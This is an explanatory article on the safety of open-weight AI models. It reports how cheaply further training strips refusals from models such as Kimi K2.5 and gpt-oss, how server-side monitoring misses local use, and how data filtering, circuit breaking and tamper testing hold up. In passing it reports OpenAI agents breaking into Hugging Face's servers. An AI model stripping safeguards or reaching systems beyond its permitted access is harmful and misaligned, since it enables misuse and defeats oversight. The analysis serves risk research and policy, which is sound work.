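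A company's classifiers run on its servers, where they check requests and answers. If the model runs on a user's computer, the requests never reach those servers. The company also has no account to ban and no opportunity to ask who the user is. It could publish a classifier with the model, but the user can leave it off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats external safeguards on open models as trivial to disable. The explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that some monitoring may remain possible when people use an open model through a cloud company.

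Developers also lose the ability to fix mistakes. When testers find a jailbreak in ChatGPT, OpenAI can update the service for everyone. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but people who have the old one can keep it and pass it on.

That leaves what the developer built into the parameters, which is the knowledge the model has or lacks and its training to refuse some requests. A user can change both by training the model further. Researchers call such changes tampering.

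### The price of removing refusals

In a safety evaluation published in April 2026, Yong and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 refused fewer weapons-related questions than the closed models of the time. They also tested whether tampering could remove its refusals. About $500 of further training reduced the share of harmful requests it refused on a standard test from 100% to 5%.

Moonshot could respond to the first finding by training its next model to refuse more questions about weapons. The second finding suggests this would do little to stop a person with $500 and some skill, since Kimi K2.5 went from refusing every request on the test to refusing almost none. The 88.9% refusal rate that Reflection AI reports for Beam likewise applies only to the model as released.

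FAR.AI spent a similar sum, about $278, to find a universal jailbreak for Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google can block a jailbreak it learns about and ban the accounts that use it, but a tampered copy of Kimi K2.5 keeps working for as long as someone has the file.

Tampering need not make a model less capable, and therefore less useful to an attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests.

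RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. The think tank's Steph Guerra said that the models' abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She stressed that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent.

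Removing a model's safety training has been cheap for some time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Many people don't need to pay anything, because others share the altered models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version without refusals.

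Many users' lack of skill still limits the removal of safeguards to some extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will probably lack both the skill and the motive to remove them, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. But copies with the safeguards already removed reduce the skill required. AI agents may reduce it further by doing the engineering, according to the forum essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

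### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing dangerous documents before training might withstand further training better than a trained refusal, because the model would have no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each learned from 550 billion tokens of text, but the researchers removed different amounts of biology from the training text.

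The filter worked in two stages. First, software searched each document for a list of terms common in dual-use biology papers, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove, so that a history of vaccination, for example, could stay in. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the documents flagged in the first stage, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

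The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, although guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second, harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

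The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, and often much sooner.

The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. The experiment therefore does not show how well the filter would hold against someone willing to spend $10,000. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also objects to measuring attacks in steps, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The models in the experiment were also small and much weaker than Kimi K2.5. A larger model costs more to retrain, but it may also be better at inferring what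 the filter removed.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and saw no clear difference in biology performance.

Later evidence from a model of genetic sequences is also discouraging. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that the model, trained on filtered data, regained the ability that filtering had removed in less than an hour on one chip.

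### Supplying the knowledge from outside

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if a user supplies it in the prompt. Similarly, the cinema chatbot cannot reveal a film's ending if it was never given that information. But if a customer pastes in a review that gives the ending away, the chatbot can read the review and answer questions about it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the questions with and without the abstracts, which contained the answers. Without an abstract, a model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstracts. Many AI agents can search the web, so an agent built on a filtered model might find such text by itself.

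The researchers point out that a person who can search for the document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is a good answer when the danger is a single fact, but a weaker one when someone needs help to understand twenty papers, reconcile them and apply them to a failed experiment. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model's general reasoning in place, and Anthropic worries most about help with research.

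The same property could be useful in a closed model. A company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only when a verified scientist is using it. An attacker who got past the model's refusals would then learn less about dual-use biology from it.

### Unlearning and training against tampering

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that trains the finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous material but keep them the same for harmless material. They also tried adding latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This is meant to prepare the model for tampering.

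Before tampering, these methods worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But they failed quickly under further training, even on text that had nothing to do with biology. A company that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

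Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models bad at answering dangerous questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods therefore works better than using either alone, although the combination also has a limit.

| Built into the model | What it withstood | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Plain harmful requests | About $500 of further training, in Kimi K2.5 |
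| Circuit breaking | Dangerous text supplied with the question | Further training, even on harmless text |
| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps of further training | Dangerous text supplied with the question |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Most attacks of a single kind | Further training combined with supplied text |

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training their models on false information about dangerous biology. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with the subject.

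These methods have not yet solved the problem. The Singapore Consensus calls for unlearning that better resists tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against at least some of the changes a user can make. Guerra thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever build a tamper-resistant model, though she adds that closed models can be tampered with too.

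### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that cannot rely on its safeguards after release should find out how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialist data but not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology.

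The altered gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold. In tests by SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

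OpenAI also considered whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss beat the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 by about three to five points. The researchers had given only gpt-oss the extra training, so the true difference was probably smaller.

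OpenAI's test is much more demanding than counting refusals, because it assumes that attackers will succeed in removing them. But OpenAI was judging its own product and could test only the methods it had in 2025. Attackers can apply better methods to the same parameters for years.

Comparing a model only with those already available also allows capabilities to rise in small steps. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the best open model at the time. Each can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, yet the last model scores 15 points above the starting level. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as the High threshold OpenAI had.

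Few developers test open models this carefully. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

### The case for open release

Open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings, and let organisations run it without sending their data to another company. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. For example, CBS News reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents,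 because safeguards on closed models had blocked parts of the investigation.

The companies also argued that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei replied that open weights could just as easily make safeguards harder to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of his concern, saying that attackers may be able to study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

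Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. But Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how people use their closed models and publish what they find, while nobody can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Published cases would therefore mostly involve closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally.

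In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risk. That was reasonable for the models of 2024. For models that could substantially help with biological weapons, the forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openness would need to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% to make up for the expected harm. Its author doubts that the gain would be that large, but counts safety research by outsiders as a real benefit.

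These estimates are very uncertain, which is a reason to delay publishing the parameters of a model that is close to a dangerous threshold. The developer can still publish them later, but cannot recall them once they are out. This reason for waiting is weak for models well below the threshold.

### What a gap of months means for closed models

The Singapore Consensus says advanced open-weight models are "only several months" behind the leading closed ones. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in September. However good the closed model's filters are, they can delay an attacker by only eight months, because from September the attacker can use the open model instead. Distillation from closed models may help to keep the gap short.

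This is a strong argument against relying on filters alone, but filters still have value. By September the closed developer may have a more capable model, and its filters would still restrict access to capabilities that open models lack. The delay is also useful in itself, as AISI argues. The argument also depends on developers continuing to release open models as the dangers grow.

The gap also varies by subject. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. But The Decoder reported that the British and American governments' joint assessment found it well behind leading American models in cybersecurity. In biology, RAND found comparable abilities, which suggests that the gap is too narrow to rely on.

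### RAND's layered strategy

Someone with a capable open model still needs materials and a laboratory, and other people may notice what they are doing. In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy for stopping or discouraging attackers at each of these points. Guerra and her co-authors propose nine measures in four groups. The last column covers an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

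| Group | Measures | Effect on a private user of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information (three) | Include safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive AI systems | Only what is built into the model applies |
| Access to materials (one) | Wider screening of products and customers | Still applies |
| Detection of misuse (two) | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and shared warning signs | Monitoring misses private use, but suppliers may notice something |
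| Deterrence (three) | Early warning, attribution of an attack, and rapid response to an outbreak | Still applies |

Controls on materials are especially important for open models, because screening orders for gene synthesis (made-to-order DNA) works the same way whichever model the buyer used. But an attacker may use several models and suppliers, so that each provider sees only ambiguous signs, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. RAND wants companies, agencies and governments to share these signs, as some AI companies have agreed to do with signs of distillation.

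Different attackers call for different measures. A lone person with little money may give up if they can't get the information or materials. A state programme has its own scientists and suppliers, so model safeguards alone will not slow it down. Guerra thinks early detection and attribution might deter a state, because it has less reason to attack if others can contain the outbreak quickly and prove who caused it. A well-funded group that does not fear punishment is a difficult case between the two. Rapid response would still limit the harm from such a group's attack, even if it did not deter it.

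Guerra explained on a RAND podcast in October (RAND, 2026) that the strategy focuses on disasters at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. It does not cover chemical attacks or smaller biological ones, although some of its measures would help against those too.

Guerra also wants limits on the most easily misused biological datasets, many of which academic researchers now publish freely. Limits could slow science, so she proposes tiered access for legitimate researchers, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Access to human genome data is already tiered to protect privacy.

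Several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. A buyer turned away by an American DNA company could try one abroad, and the United States does not control whether Moonshot publishes its next model. Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. But some of the measures will take years to build, and RAND warns against waiting until the danger is undeniable.
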